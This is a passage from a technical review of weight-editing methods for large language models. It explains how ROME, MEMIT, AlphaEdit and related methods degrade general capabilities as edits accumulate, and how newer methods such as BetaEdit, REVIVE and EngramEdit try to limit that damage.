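Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* that a single edit with KN (Knowledge Neurons) reduced LLaMA 7B's scores to nearly zero on all eight of their tasks. KN, a different method from ROME and MEMIT, looks for the individual neurons linked to a fact and changes their weights. It was also the outlier in the tests by Li and colleagues, where ten KN edits left Llama 2 writing gibberish.

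### A single edit that breaks the model

A rarer failure, specific to ROME, is what *Rebuilding ROME* calls a disabling edit. After one, the model repeats one word over and over, fails at general tasks, loses earlier edits and can't be edited again. Gupta and colleagues credit two other groups with observing this independently, one of them in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024).

They found the cause in the code that Meng and colleagues had published with ROME. The formula in the ROME paper uses the averaged key k∗ throughout. The code used k∗ in some places and, in others, the key from the plain prompt with no random prefix, here written k°:

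Formula in the paper: change to W = (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Formula in the code: change to W = (v∗ − Wk°)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k°)

The denominator in the paper's formula is the squared length of the whitened k∗, which is always positive. The denominator in the code is the dot product of two different whitened keys. It comes close to zero when those keys are nearly at right angles, and dividing by it then makes the update enormous. (Gupta and colleagues established by experiment that mixing the keys causes the collapse. The near-zero denominator is an inference from the two formulas.)

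The toy example from earlier, with C = diag(4, 1) and k∗ = (1, 1), shows what happens. Let k° be (1, −0.2). The denominator falls from 1.25 to 0.05, and each key receives the following share of the desired change:

| Key | Formula in the paper | Formula in the code |
|---|---|---|
| k∗ = (1, 1) | 100% | 2,500% |
| k° = (1, −0.2) | 4% | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 20% | 500% |
| (0, 1) | 80% | 2,000% |

With the code's formula, the plain prompt still receives exactly the intended change, so the edit passes the efficacy test while everything else goes wrong. Two keys for the same subject rarely differ this much. They might when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because attention then has no earlier words to draw on, whereas most of the prompts used to compute k∗ begin with other text.

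Gupta and colleagues tried two corrections. r-ROME uses k∗ everywhere, as Meng and colleagues intended, and p-ROME uses k° everywhere. Both removed the giant updates. These are the scores in per cent for 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, first with each edit made to a fresh copy of the model and then with all of them made in sequence:

| Version | Edits per model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
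|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1 | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 |
| r-ROME | 1 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |
| p-ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 |
| Original code | 5,000 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 5,000 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 5,000 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

The fault does not show in the original code's efficacy on single edits, which is 99.9%. In GPT-2 XL, the correction even lowered the combined score for single edits slightly, from 89.35 to 89.18. But in a long sequence, one disabling edit is enough to ruin the model. If one edit in 1,000 were disabling (a figure chosen only for illustration), the probability of at least one disabling edit would be about 1% in a sequence of twelve edits and above 99% in a sequence of 5,000.

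r-ROME also preserved the model's performance on four language tasks, including sentiment analysis and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, which the original code lost almost at once. But it doesn't make long sequences safe. After 5,000 edits, specificity was 59.5%, against 83.5% for the unedited GPT-J in the MEMIT paper and 50% for choosing at random. Gupta and colleagues say that general performance still declines at scale and regard this as an inherent limitation of ROME.

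### Accumulated edits: the evidence of 2024

Gu and colleagues were among the first to test edited models on a wide range of tasks. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B with questions from zsRE, then tested arithmetic, inference, two kinds of question answering, choosing dialogue replies, summarisation, finding names in text, and classifying sentiment. With ROME, scores fluctuated but trended downwards as edits accumulated. With MEMIT, scores also fell in most cases as the number of facts in a single batch grew.

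In tests by Li and colleagues, which applied edits one at a time, the breaking point was between 20 and 100 edits for ROME and between 50 and 500 for MEMIT. All scores are percentages.

| Edits | ROME, Llama 2: MMLU | ROME, Llama 2: GSM8K | ROME, Mistral: MMLU | MEMIT, Llama 2: MMLU | MEMIT, Llama 2: GSM8K | MEMIT, Mistral: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 62.3 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 62.3 |
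| 10 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 62.3 | 45.7 | 15.0 | 62.6 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 61.5 | 45.8 | 14.4 | 62.5 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 38.6 | 45.7 | 15.1 | 62.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 24.6 |
| 500 | – | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After 50 ROME edits, Llama 2 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. On CommonsenseQA it scored 20.3%, where guessing gives 20%. After 100 edits it scored far below chance, which means it had stopped naming an option. Li and colleagues call this the muting effect. When they continued to 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, a relative of MEMIT, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

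The problem about downloads shows an intermediate stage of damage. After 50 edits, the model edited with ROME still wrote fluent steps but reached the wrong answer, 9. The model edited with MEMIT also got it wrong, answering 306. This one problem is weak evidence of general damage, though, because MEMIT's overall score on GSM8K had not yet fallen.

There are reasons to doubt the table's exact numbers. GRACE's scores fall to zero by 100 edits, even though this editing method leaves the model's own weights frozen. Ten of its twelve non-zero scores either match ROME's or differ from them by a whole number of percentage points, a pattern that separate measurements would almost never produce. ROME's scores on the chat version of Llama 2 are also nearly the same as those on the base model. After one edit, both models score 15.3% on GSM8K, although the unedited chat model scored 20.3%.

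Li and colleagues conclude that chat models decline more slowly than base models, which is relevant to editing behaviour because researchers usually do that on chat models. The Mistral results don't support this conclusion. After 100 ROME edits, the chat version scored 18.8% on MMLU and the base version scored zero, but after 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version scored zero and the base version scored 24.6%. In a family of models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models declined more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT.

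Li and colleagues also tested edited models on TruthfulQA and on ToxiGen, which measures whether a model can recognise toxic statements. They concluded that a few dozen factual edits can already weaken a model's safety. But with many editing methods, scores improved again at 100 edits. They suspect this happened because the model had by then lost so much of its knowledge. If so, a safety score can't be interpreted without also testing whether the model still works.

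### Medical facts that changed unrelated behaviour

Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested repeated updates with *MedKIT*, a benchmark built from the results of cancer trials. Each update states that one treatment is superior to, inferior to, or no different from another for a particular condition. They gave 283 updates from 2025 onwards to five chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in 48 weekly batches, each on top of the last.

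They then measured general skills with CapTrack, a set of tests in three parts: latent competence (what a model can do), behavioural preferences (what it tends to do) and protocol compliance (how well it keeps to the required form). The table gives the average loss relative to the unedited model, in per cent. The fine-tuning row gives the range for three methods that train LoRA additions. MEMOIR is a memory-based method like GRACE and WISE.

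| Method | Latent competence | Behavioural preferences | Protocol compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 78.7 | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| MEMIT | 35.5 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| WISE | 10.2 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | 3.5–5.3 | 3.8–5.3 | 3.5–5.6 |
| MEMOIR | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| GRACE | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

Thede and colleagues counted only losses and treated every improvement as zero, so random variation alone produces a positive average loss. Reported losses of 3% to 5% may therefore reflect little real damage, but random variation can't explain the results for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Models edited with either method lost factual knowledge and the ability to work in several languages. They also got worse at following instructions, keeping to a format, handling multi-turn conversations and citing sources.

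None of the 283 updates was about following instructions or conducting a conversation, so edits to facts can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. The averages can't show whether the models acquired new tendencies or simply became incoherent. Incoherence is the more likely explanation for AlphaEdit, since editing with it removed more than three quarters of the model's latent competence. With MEMIT, both may have happened.

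Fine-tuning made the updates more successfully than MEMIT or AlphaEdit and did far less harm to general skills. It raised accuracy on the updates by 49 points, while MEMIT raised it by 21 points on average and AlphaEdit lowered it by about ten.

The results for Qwen3 4B show how easily a test can miss such damage. MEMIT raised the model's accuracy by 45.4 points on the updates and lowered it by only 3.8 points on neighbouring medical facts. The edit looks successful by those measures, but when Thede and colleagues asked the model to compare treatments in its own words, its score fell by 72.6 points. With AlphaEdit, the score on this task fell by exactly the same amount, which would happen if both scores had dropped to zero.

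Two features of the experiment may have made MEMIT look worse than it would elsewhere. Thede and colleagues chose each method's settings for accuracy on the updates, checking the effect on neighbouring facts but not on general skills. Gentler settings might have done less harm but written the updates less reliably. The medical updates are also unusually alike, with one question format and three possible answers. When Thede and colleagues used MEMIT to write ordinary Wikidata facts into Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 1.9 points on average, compared with 56.3 points for Llama after the medical updates.

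### Why the studies disagree about the breaking point

A second recent result is more favourable to MEMIT. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, made edits one after another and scored the model on how many earlier edits it still reproduced and on its answers about neighbouring facts. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, both scores had fallen to zero by 25 edits, and the same collapse occurred on GPT-J. With MEMIT on GPT-J, both stayed at 100% through the last recorded checkpoint.

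This was a side result in a single independent researcher's paper on a different question, and it did not cover general skills. Singh uses it to withdraw an earlier claim that all methods that edit weights collapse under repeated use. It supports a distinction between ROME and MEMIT but does not show that MEMIT is safe. In the MedKIT experiment, models edited with MEMIT scored about three points lower, on average, on questions about earlier updates than they had before any editing.

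Set side by side, the results look hard to reconcile:

| Source | Model and method | Edits | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | GPT-2 XL, ROME | 25, one at a time | Earlier edits reproduced | 0% |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-J, r-ROME | 5,000, one at a time | New answer more probable than old | 97.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 500, one at a time | MMLU | 0% |
| Thede and colleagues | Five models, MEMIT | 283, in 48 batches | Latent competence | 35.5% lost |
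| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000, in one batch | Fluency | 622.4 → 619.9 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Singh checks whether the correct answer appears in the text the model writes, so a model that produces gibberish scores zero. The same model would score about 50% on CounterFact, which tests a choice between two answers. The fluency score in the MEMIT paper mainly detects repetition, and a model could get much worse at arithmetic without repeating itself.

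The measure can't fully explain why ROME collapsed at 25 edits while r-ROME survived through 5,000, because r-ROME also preserved performance on general tasks. The fault in the original code could explain the rest. If Singh's tests used the original formula, a disabling edit would produce such an early collapse on two models. ROME's slower decline on Llama 2, from 44% on MMLU at 20 edits to 27% at 50, looks more like gradually accumulating damage.

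The damage also depends on whether the facts are written in one batch or several. MEMIT accounts for overlap between keys in the same batch, but not for facts from earlier batches. This would help explain why GPT-J still wrote fluent text after 10,000 facts were edited in one batch, while Llama 2 stopped producing text after 500 facts were edited one at a time. However, the number of batches does not determine the outcome on its own. Thede and colleagues repeated their experiment with 98 daily batches instead of 48 weekly ones and reached the same conclusions.

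Finally, weaker models' scores have less room to fall. GPT-2 XL scored 21.0% on MMLU both before and after Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits with MEMIT. Guessing would score 25%, so this shows only that the model was still giving answers. Its score on the reasoning tasks in BBH halved from 3.8%.

### Why damage accumulates

The most direct explanation is that the weights drift further from their trained values with every edit. Gu and colleagues measured this for ROME on GPT-2 XL by adding up the absolute changes to all the entries of the edited matrix:

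| ROME edits | Sum of absolute changes | Entries changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,079 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 27,072 | 28.9% |
| 10 | 52,245 | 46.2% |
| 15 | 63,248 | 52.2% |

After only 15 edits, more than half of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by over 17.1% of their original value. The model uses this matrix to process all text, including text unrelated to the edited facts. Gu and colleagues call this overfitting to the new facts. Their remedy, RECT, described in the next section, limits how many entries an edit may change. Gupta and colleagues also found that individual updates grow larger as a sequence proceeds, even with r-ROME, possibly because each new edit has to overcome the drift left by earlier ones as well as the model's original answer.

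The harm from many edits depends on the directions of their changes as well as the size, because the changes can cancel or add up at a given key. Suppose every edit leaks 1% of its change to some unrelated key. If 283 edits push in unrelated directions, the leaks partly cancel and the typical total is about 17% of one edit's change (1% times the square root of 283). If all 283 push towards the same value, the total is about 94%, by the same calculation as for the edits with "I" as their subject.

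CounterFact's edits are closer to the first case, because they write many different cities, languages and employers. MedKIT's are closer to the second, because its 283 updates have only three different answers. This may be why MedKIT's edits did so much damage, but that explanation is an inference from the leakage formula, since Thede and colleagues did not measure the keys. Edits to a disposition would also be closer to the second case, because each one would teach the same disapproval or the same readiness to admit a mistake.

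Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, propose a third mechanism, in which an edit distorts how the model arranges related entities internally. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities, each with a place on three circles. A fact might be that one entity is two places clockwise from another on the first circle. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts it had seen, depending on the circle, and could also infer facts it had never seen. When they plotted its internal states, the entities formed a ring.

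They then used ROME to give the model a false neighbour for one entity, one to four places away from the true one. The table shows how far the model's recall fell on a different circle, whose facts ROME was supposed to preserve. The last column shows how much the distances between the model's internal states for the entities changed, as a multiple of the original distances.

| Places moved | Fall in recall (points) | Change in distances |
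|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75.4 | 27.3 |

Even correcting a fact the model had got wrong lowered recall by about 22 points on average. Such a small model is far more fragile than Llama 2, which showed no measurable harm after ten edits, so these results are little help in predicting the damage to a real language model.

Nishi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the months of the year also form a ring. They used MEMIT to write 36 false statements in batches of four. For example, they changed the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring was distorted and the lower the model scored on a version of MMLU with step-by-step reasoning. Every case used 36 edits, so the damage depends on the content of the edits as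 well as their number.

Nishi and colleagues consider this strong evidence, though not formal proof, that the distortion causes the loss. But inserting a false answer further from the true one probably also requires a larger change to the weights, and that larger change could cause both the distortion and the loss. Comparing near and far false answers whose edits change the weights by the same amount would help separate the two explanations.

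If attitudes have a similar arrangement, with related acts placed near one another according to how wrong the model rates them, then making a mild objection firmer would be a shorter move than turning approval into condemnation, and might do less damage. Nobody has measured this, and a model may not organise its moral judgements this way.

### Why studies of behaviour report so little damage

BehaviorBench measures capabilities after single edits, and PALETTE makes twelve edits. With so few edits, factual editing also does almost no measurable harm. Llama 2 and Mistral lost at most 0.9 points after ten edits with ROME or MEMIT, on tests that let the model write out its working. PALETTE also uses r-ROME, which avoids edits that disable the model. The studies of behavioural and factual edits therefore agree where they can be compared, and the reports of collapse come from sequences of edits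 several times longer.

Changing a disposition thoroughly could easily require such a sequence. ROME's edits to moral judgements mostly failed when the action was reworded, so teaching a model to condemn lying by doctors, car dealers and employees, each in several wordings, could take dozens or hundreds of edits. These edits would share a target and often a sentence pattern, like MedKIT's updates. A loss of one point after one edit is therefore no basis for predicting the damage after a hundred.

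The behavioural studies also use coarse tests. BehaviorBench relies on very short answers, and PALETTE on programming problems that the unedited model mostly failed. After 283 updates, Qwen3 4B did well on short medical questions but failed completely when it had to answer in its own words. An edit to behaviour is supposed to change how a model writes and converses, so its side effects are most likely to appear in long answers and conversations of several turns. Averages over five edits would also miss a fault that affects one edit in 1,000.

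A more informative experiment would apply 10, 50 and then 200 edits for one disposition to a chat model. At each stage, it would test the model on arithmetic problems with the working shown, formatting instructions and conversations about unrelated subjects. Applying the same number of unrelated factual edits to a second copy of the model would show whether edits for the same disposition do more damage.

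## Methods that try to protect capabilities

Most methods for protecting a model's capabilities try to limit the drift that builds up in the edited matrix. Some restrict the change without considering which inputs it affects. Others choose inputs whose outputs should stay the same. A third group leaves the original matrix unchanged and stores the edit elsewhere.

### Restricting the change: RECT, PRUNE and orthogonal editing

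RECT, the remedy that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes an edit with ROME or MEMIT and then discards part of it. For every entry of the matrix it calculates the relative change:

δ = |change in the weight ÷ original weight|

RECT keeps the edit's largest changes relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. Keeping the top 40% preserved over 94% of efficacy and generalisation and improved specificity, while keeping only 20% could weaken the edits. Keeping a random 40% worked less well. In GPT-2 XL, RECT protected summarisation and question answering better than unrestricted editing did, but sentiment classification remained a problem.

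Relative change, δ, is a doubtful measure of which weight changes matter. A change of 0.01 to a weight of 0.001 has a δ of 10 and is kept, while a change of 0.05 to a weight of 1 has a δ of 0.05 and may be deleted, although the second change is five times as large. After entries are deleted, the update is also generally no longer rank-one, so it can push different inputs in different directions.

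PRUNE limits the edited matrix's condition number, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest non-zero one. For example, the matrix diag(2, 1) has a condition number of 2. If edits raise the 2 to 20, the condition number becomes 20, and small variations in a key's first entry can outweigh the information in its second. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROME and MEMIT greatly increase both the condition number and the overall size of the edited matrix, and that RECT and AlphaEdit slow this growth but don't stop it.

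Their own method, MOSE, keeps both quantities exactly constant. It multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. The new matrix is W′ = RW, and

W′ᵀW′ = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

The singular values of a matrix depend only on this product, so they stay the same. MOSE chooses the R that minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the old keys and the new facts. This minimisation has a closed-form solution. MOSE edits the layer selected as most suitable and the two next to it.

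Xu and colleagues made 4,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time. The last column gives efficacy for a second dataset, whose edits change the definitions of concepts. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Efficacy, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 56.9 | 32.9 | 25.2 | 35.3 |
| PRUNE | 78.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 |
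| AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 70.1 |
| MOSE | 98.9 | 98.6 | 89.7 | 78.6 |

The MOSE paper reports that the method retained 95.73% of general abilities on four tasks: inference, summarisation, question answering and sentiment classification. MOSE took 18.6 seconds per edit, compared with 12.1 for ROME.

A constant condition number does not in itself protect the model's knowledge. Xu and colleagues show that the condition number stays constant when the matrix is multiplied by random orthogonal matrices, but a random rotation would also scramble the layer's outputs. The protection in MOSE must therefore come largely from the error term for the old keys, which MEMIT also has. Orthogonality adds a limit on how far the matrix can drift. It also restricts the edit, because R can turn the layer's output at the edited key but cannot make it longer, so one layer cannot produce a target value longer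 than its current output.

### AlphaEdit's guarantee

MEMIT balances the disturbance to old keys against the error on new facts, so enough new facts can outweigh the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the part of the weight change that would affect the old keys.

Let K₀ again hold the sampled keys, one per column. Suppose that P is a matrix for which PK₀ = 0, and restrict every edit to the form DP, where D can be any matrix of the right size. Then

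(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀ + D(PK₀) = WK₀

The layer's output for every sampled key stays exactly the same, however large D is.

To construct P, AlphaEdit starts from K₀K₀ᵀ, the key covariance that ROME calls C. An eigenvector u of this matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, by a factor μ called the eigenvalue. Multiplying K₀K₀ᵀu = μu by uᵀ gives, for a u of length 1,

|K₀ᵀu|² = μ

The eigenvalue is therefore the sum of the squared components of the sampled keys along u. If it is zero, no sampled key has any component in that direction. AlphaEdit takes the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero as the columns of a matrix U₀ and sets P = U₀U₀ᵀ. Multiplying a key by P keeps the part that lies in the space these eigenvectors span, called the null space, and removes the rest.

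The edit then minimises the error on the new facts plus two penalties, one on changes at the keys of earlier edits and one on the size of the update. ROME and MEMIT have no equivalent of the first penalty.

A small example shows what happens to a key that the sample leaves out. Take a matrix with a single output, W = (2, 3), and a sample that consists of one key, (2, 0). Then K₀K₀ᵀ = diag(4, 0) and P = diag(0, 1), so an edit can change only the right-hand weight. To raise the output at k∗ = (1, 1) from 5 to 9, that weight has to rise by 4, which gives W′ = (2, 7) if the size penalty is ignored:

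| Key | Role | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | In the sample | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | Edited | 5 | 9 |
| (0, 1) | Not in the sample | 3 | 7 |

The omitted key receives the whole change. ROME does almost the same when a feature is very rare in its sample, as in the earlier example with C = diag(4, 0.01). AlphaEdit is the extreme case because it protects sampled keys completely and omitted directions not at all.

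The output at the omitted key can also change by more than the output at the edited key. If the edited key were (1, 0.1), most of it would lie in the protected direction, so the right-hand weight would have to rise by 40 to produce the same increase of 4. The output at the omitted key, (0, 1), would then rise from 3 to 43. The size penalty prevents such extreme updates, but the output at the edited key then rises by less than the intended 4.

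### AlphaEdit's results up to 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with the published code, making 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Each cell shows the original result first, then theirs.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Specificity, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9 / 99.3 | 94.2 / 93.4 | 67.9 / 69.0 | 89.5 |
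| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 / 99.5 | 94.0 / 94.6 | 66.4 / 66.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 / 99.8 | 96.4 / 96.1 | 75.5 / 75.7 | 83.4 |

The edits succeeded, but Llama 3 lost more than 20 points of specificity despite the guarantee. Neighbouring subjects have keys similar to the edited subject's key, and the guarantee doesn't cover any part of those keys outside the sampled directions. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

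One result, the consistency score for Llama 3, did not replicate. This score compares text the model writes with reference articles. The original paper reports 32.4, but Suresh and Hariharan obtained 3.4. They do not identify the cause, but their score for the unedited model was also low, at 3.6, so a difference in scoring seems more likely than a failure of the edits.

Fang and colleagues tested general skills on six tasks, including MMLU, sentiment classification and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits, where they stopped. Suresh and Hariharan also found stable performance up to 3,000 edits, but saw a decline after about 5,000. The number of safe edits depends heavily on their content, since AlphaEdit did severe damage after only 283 medical updates in the MedKIT experiment.

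### The projection is only approximate

The proof assumes that some directions are completely unused. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ normally has no zero eigenvalues, because a large sample of keys has at least a slight component in every direction. Projecting onto the exact null space would therefore remove every edit. In practice, AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below a cut-off, such as 0.02, as zero.

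If the sample in the example above also included the short key (0, 0.1), K₀K₀ᵀ would become diag(4, 0.01). P would stay the same because 0.01 is below the cut-off. The edit would then raise this key's output from 0.3 to 0.7, even though P is meant to protect keys in the sample. Ten edits that each add 4 to the right-hand weight would raise the output from 0.3 to 4.3.

Liu and colleagues measured the same effect in Llama 3 8B over 2,000 edits, by calculating how far the layer's outputs for the sampled keys had moved. The leak grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's, whether or not the method took earlier edits into account. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, give an upper limit for the leak from one edit:

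|DPK₀| ≤ |D| × |PK₀|

The size of D doesn't matter when the null space is exact, because the second factor is zero, but when the null space is only approximate, a larger D can cause a larger change in the outputs the method is meant to preserve.

BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old keys and uses it alongside the projection P. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recalculates P periodically, for example every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues report that the method still worked after 10,000 edits, by which point most existing methods had ruined the model.

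Protecting earlier edits also helps preserve general skills. The proposed explanation is that an update that avoids the keys of earlier edits overlaps less with the earlier updates, so the total change to the weights is smaller. The proof requires that no two updates work against each other. Making every update smaller, by doubling λ in MEMIT from 15,000 to 30,000, also slowed the drift but noticeably weakened the edits.

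Processing the update after the projection can also break the guarantee. Sugawara and Okada had ten parties make 500 AlphaEdit edits each to GPT-2 XL and merged the results with a standard weighted average, in which the weights are matrices. Each party's update lay almost entirely in the null space, but up to 14% of the merged update, by size, lay outside it. Efficacy was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one party made all the edits. Merging with weights that match the projection restored specificity and most of the efficacy. Applying RECT to an AlphaEdit update would probably cause a similar problem, since deleting individual entries does not keep the update in the null space either.

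### Dominant directions and REVIVE

Another approach looks for the important directions in the weights themselves, so it needs no sample of text. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used singular value decomposition to split the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B into rank-one pieces, then rebuilt the matrices from only the largest pieces, which together made up 5% of the sum of the singular values. The model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tests. This figure may overstate how much skill survived, because many GLUE tasks have only two possible answers and guessing can earn a fair share of the original score.

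In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, Zhang and colleagues added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions. Changes to the dominant input directions sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest barely affected it, possibly because keys from ordinary text extend furthest along the dominant directions. If so, the matrix C would already protect many of them.

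They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance was stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. But the dominant part of the matrix as a whole changed most sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. The rotation and the collapse clearly go together, but this timing leaves some doubt about whether the rotation starts the collapse or accompanies it.

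Their remedy, REVIVE, works with any method that changes weights. It writes the update in terms of the original matrix's output directions uᵢ and input directions vⱼ:

ΔW = Σ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

REVIVE then sets αᵢⱼ to zero if either uᵢ or vⱼ is among the dominant directions. This restricts both the inputs an edit responds to and the directions it writes in, whereas AlphaEdit restricts only the inputs.

The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, with and without REVIVE. The unedited model's specificity is 89.7%, and guessing would give 50%.

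| Method | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 55.0 → 84.6 | 48.1 → 62.2 |
| RECT | 54.9 → 80.0 | 50.6 → 63.1 |
| PRUNE | 55.7 → 69.5 | 48.6 → 54.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 → 90.1 | 52.3 → 60.2 |

Models edited with MEMIT or RECT scored nearly zero on the GLUE tasks after 3,000 edits, and those edited with AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000. With REVIVE, the models kept 86.34% of their performance on average after all 10,000 edits. REVIVE also limited the growth of the edited matrix. In GPT-J, one measure of the matrix's size rose from 106 to 20,947 with MEMIT alone, and to 163 when REVIVE was added.

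REVIVE clearly delays collapse, but the edits still affect neighbouring subjects. Specificity remained at least 26 points below the unedited model's with all four methods, so a model can do well on GLUE while giving many wrong answers about those subjects.

### Storing edits in a separate memory

GRACE and WISE avoid drift in the original weights. GRACE keeps edits as a list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces the model's hidden state with one of these vectors when an input matches. WISE stores edits in extra trainable parameters. Both need a rule for deciding when an edit applies, which can miss rewordings if it is too strict or apply the edit to unrelated inputs if it is too loose.

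This difficulty may explain why both did so badly in the stricter test by Yang and colleagues, even though GRACE did little harm to general skills in the MedKIT experiment. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds that such memories scale badly because they accumulate entries without removing outdated ones, and that they are generally more sensitive to their settings than methods like MEMIT.

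EngramEdit uses a memory that is already part of the model. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, look up a learned vector, or embedding, for each short sequence of tokens (an n-gram) and add the result to their computation. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, change only these embeddings. Their method works in three steps:

1. The model writes several rewordings of the statement to be edited, because different wordings use different n-grams.
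2. Gradient descent finds one change to the memory's output, at the last token of the subject, that makes the new answer likely across all the wordings.
3. A least-squares calculation divides this change among the embeddings involved, with a heavier penalty on changing short or common n-grams.

In the simplest form of the calculation, if a phrase uses two embeddings and one has four times the penalty of the other, the one with the larger penalty changes a quarter as much. An edit about someone called Alex would alter the embedding for "of Alex" more than the one for "Alex", because "Alex" appears in more texts and so has a larger penalty.

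Cai and colleagues tested the method on LongCat-Flash-Lite. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 99.5%, generalisation was 97.0%, and specificity was 85.2%, down from 86.8% before editing. When they fine-tuned the embeddings for the original prompts but not for rewordings, generalisation was only 59.1%. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its mean score on six general tasks. The largest decline was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, possibly because the sentences use different n-grams and editing had changed the embeddings of only some of them.

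Cai and colleagues used a different model and did not test AlphaEdit, so these results cannot be compared directly with AlphaEdit's. EngramEdit works only on models that have this kind of memory. Its edits depend even more on exact wording than ROME's, because an embedding takes effect only when its exact sequence of tokens appears. About 2% of the unseen paraphrases triggered none of the embeddings changed for the fact, and these paraphrases accounted for half of all failures to generalise.

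For facts, generated rewordings largely solve this problem because most of them contain the subject's name. Lies share no such name, so an edit against lying would need a long list of phrases. Editing a common n-gram such as "I told" would affect more lies, but also many honest statements.

### Does any of this protect behaviour?

Zhang and colleagues describe AlphaEdit's sample as factual statements, so features typical of apologies or refusals may be as rare in it as in the Wikipedia text that ROME uses. ROME places a small penalty on disturbing such features, but AlphaEdit can treat them as unused and put the whole edit there. How far this happens in real models depends on how much their keys for conversation overlap with those for factual text. REVIVE does not have this weakness, since it uses no sample. However, GLUE cannot show whether the dominant directions that REVIVE protects include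 those that matter for refusals or tone.

In the most direct behavioural test, Suresh and Hariharan ran models edited with AlphaEdit on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe. Long sequences of factual edits made refusal behaviour worse in models that had started out with good capabilities. This change was unintended, so the projection did not reliably protect at least one kind of behaviour. Models edited with AlphaEdit in the MedKIT experiment also showed large losses in behavioural preferences, though they had lost most of their other abilities too.

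Both tests measure what factual edits do to behaviour. There is much less evidence on edits that are themselves about behaviour. Lin and colleagues used AlphaEdit to copy experts' scores and measured how well the model agreed with the expert. The main experiments on RECT, BetaEdit, REVIVE, MOSE and EngramEdit all insert facts or concepts, and the general tasks they report are mostly classification, short answers and summaries. A suitable test would use one of these methods to insert a moral judgement or a personality trait, then check how well the model follows instructions and handles conversations of several turns.

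Edits to a disposition may also be harder to keep apart. Chen and colleagues show that the overlap between two updates, a and b, is a product of two factors:

overlap = (rₐ · r_b) × (vₐ · v_b)

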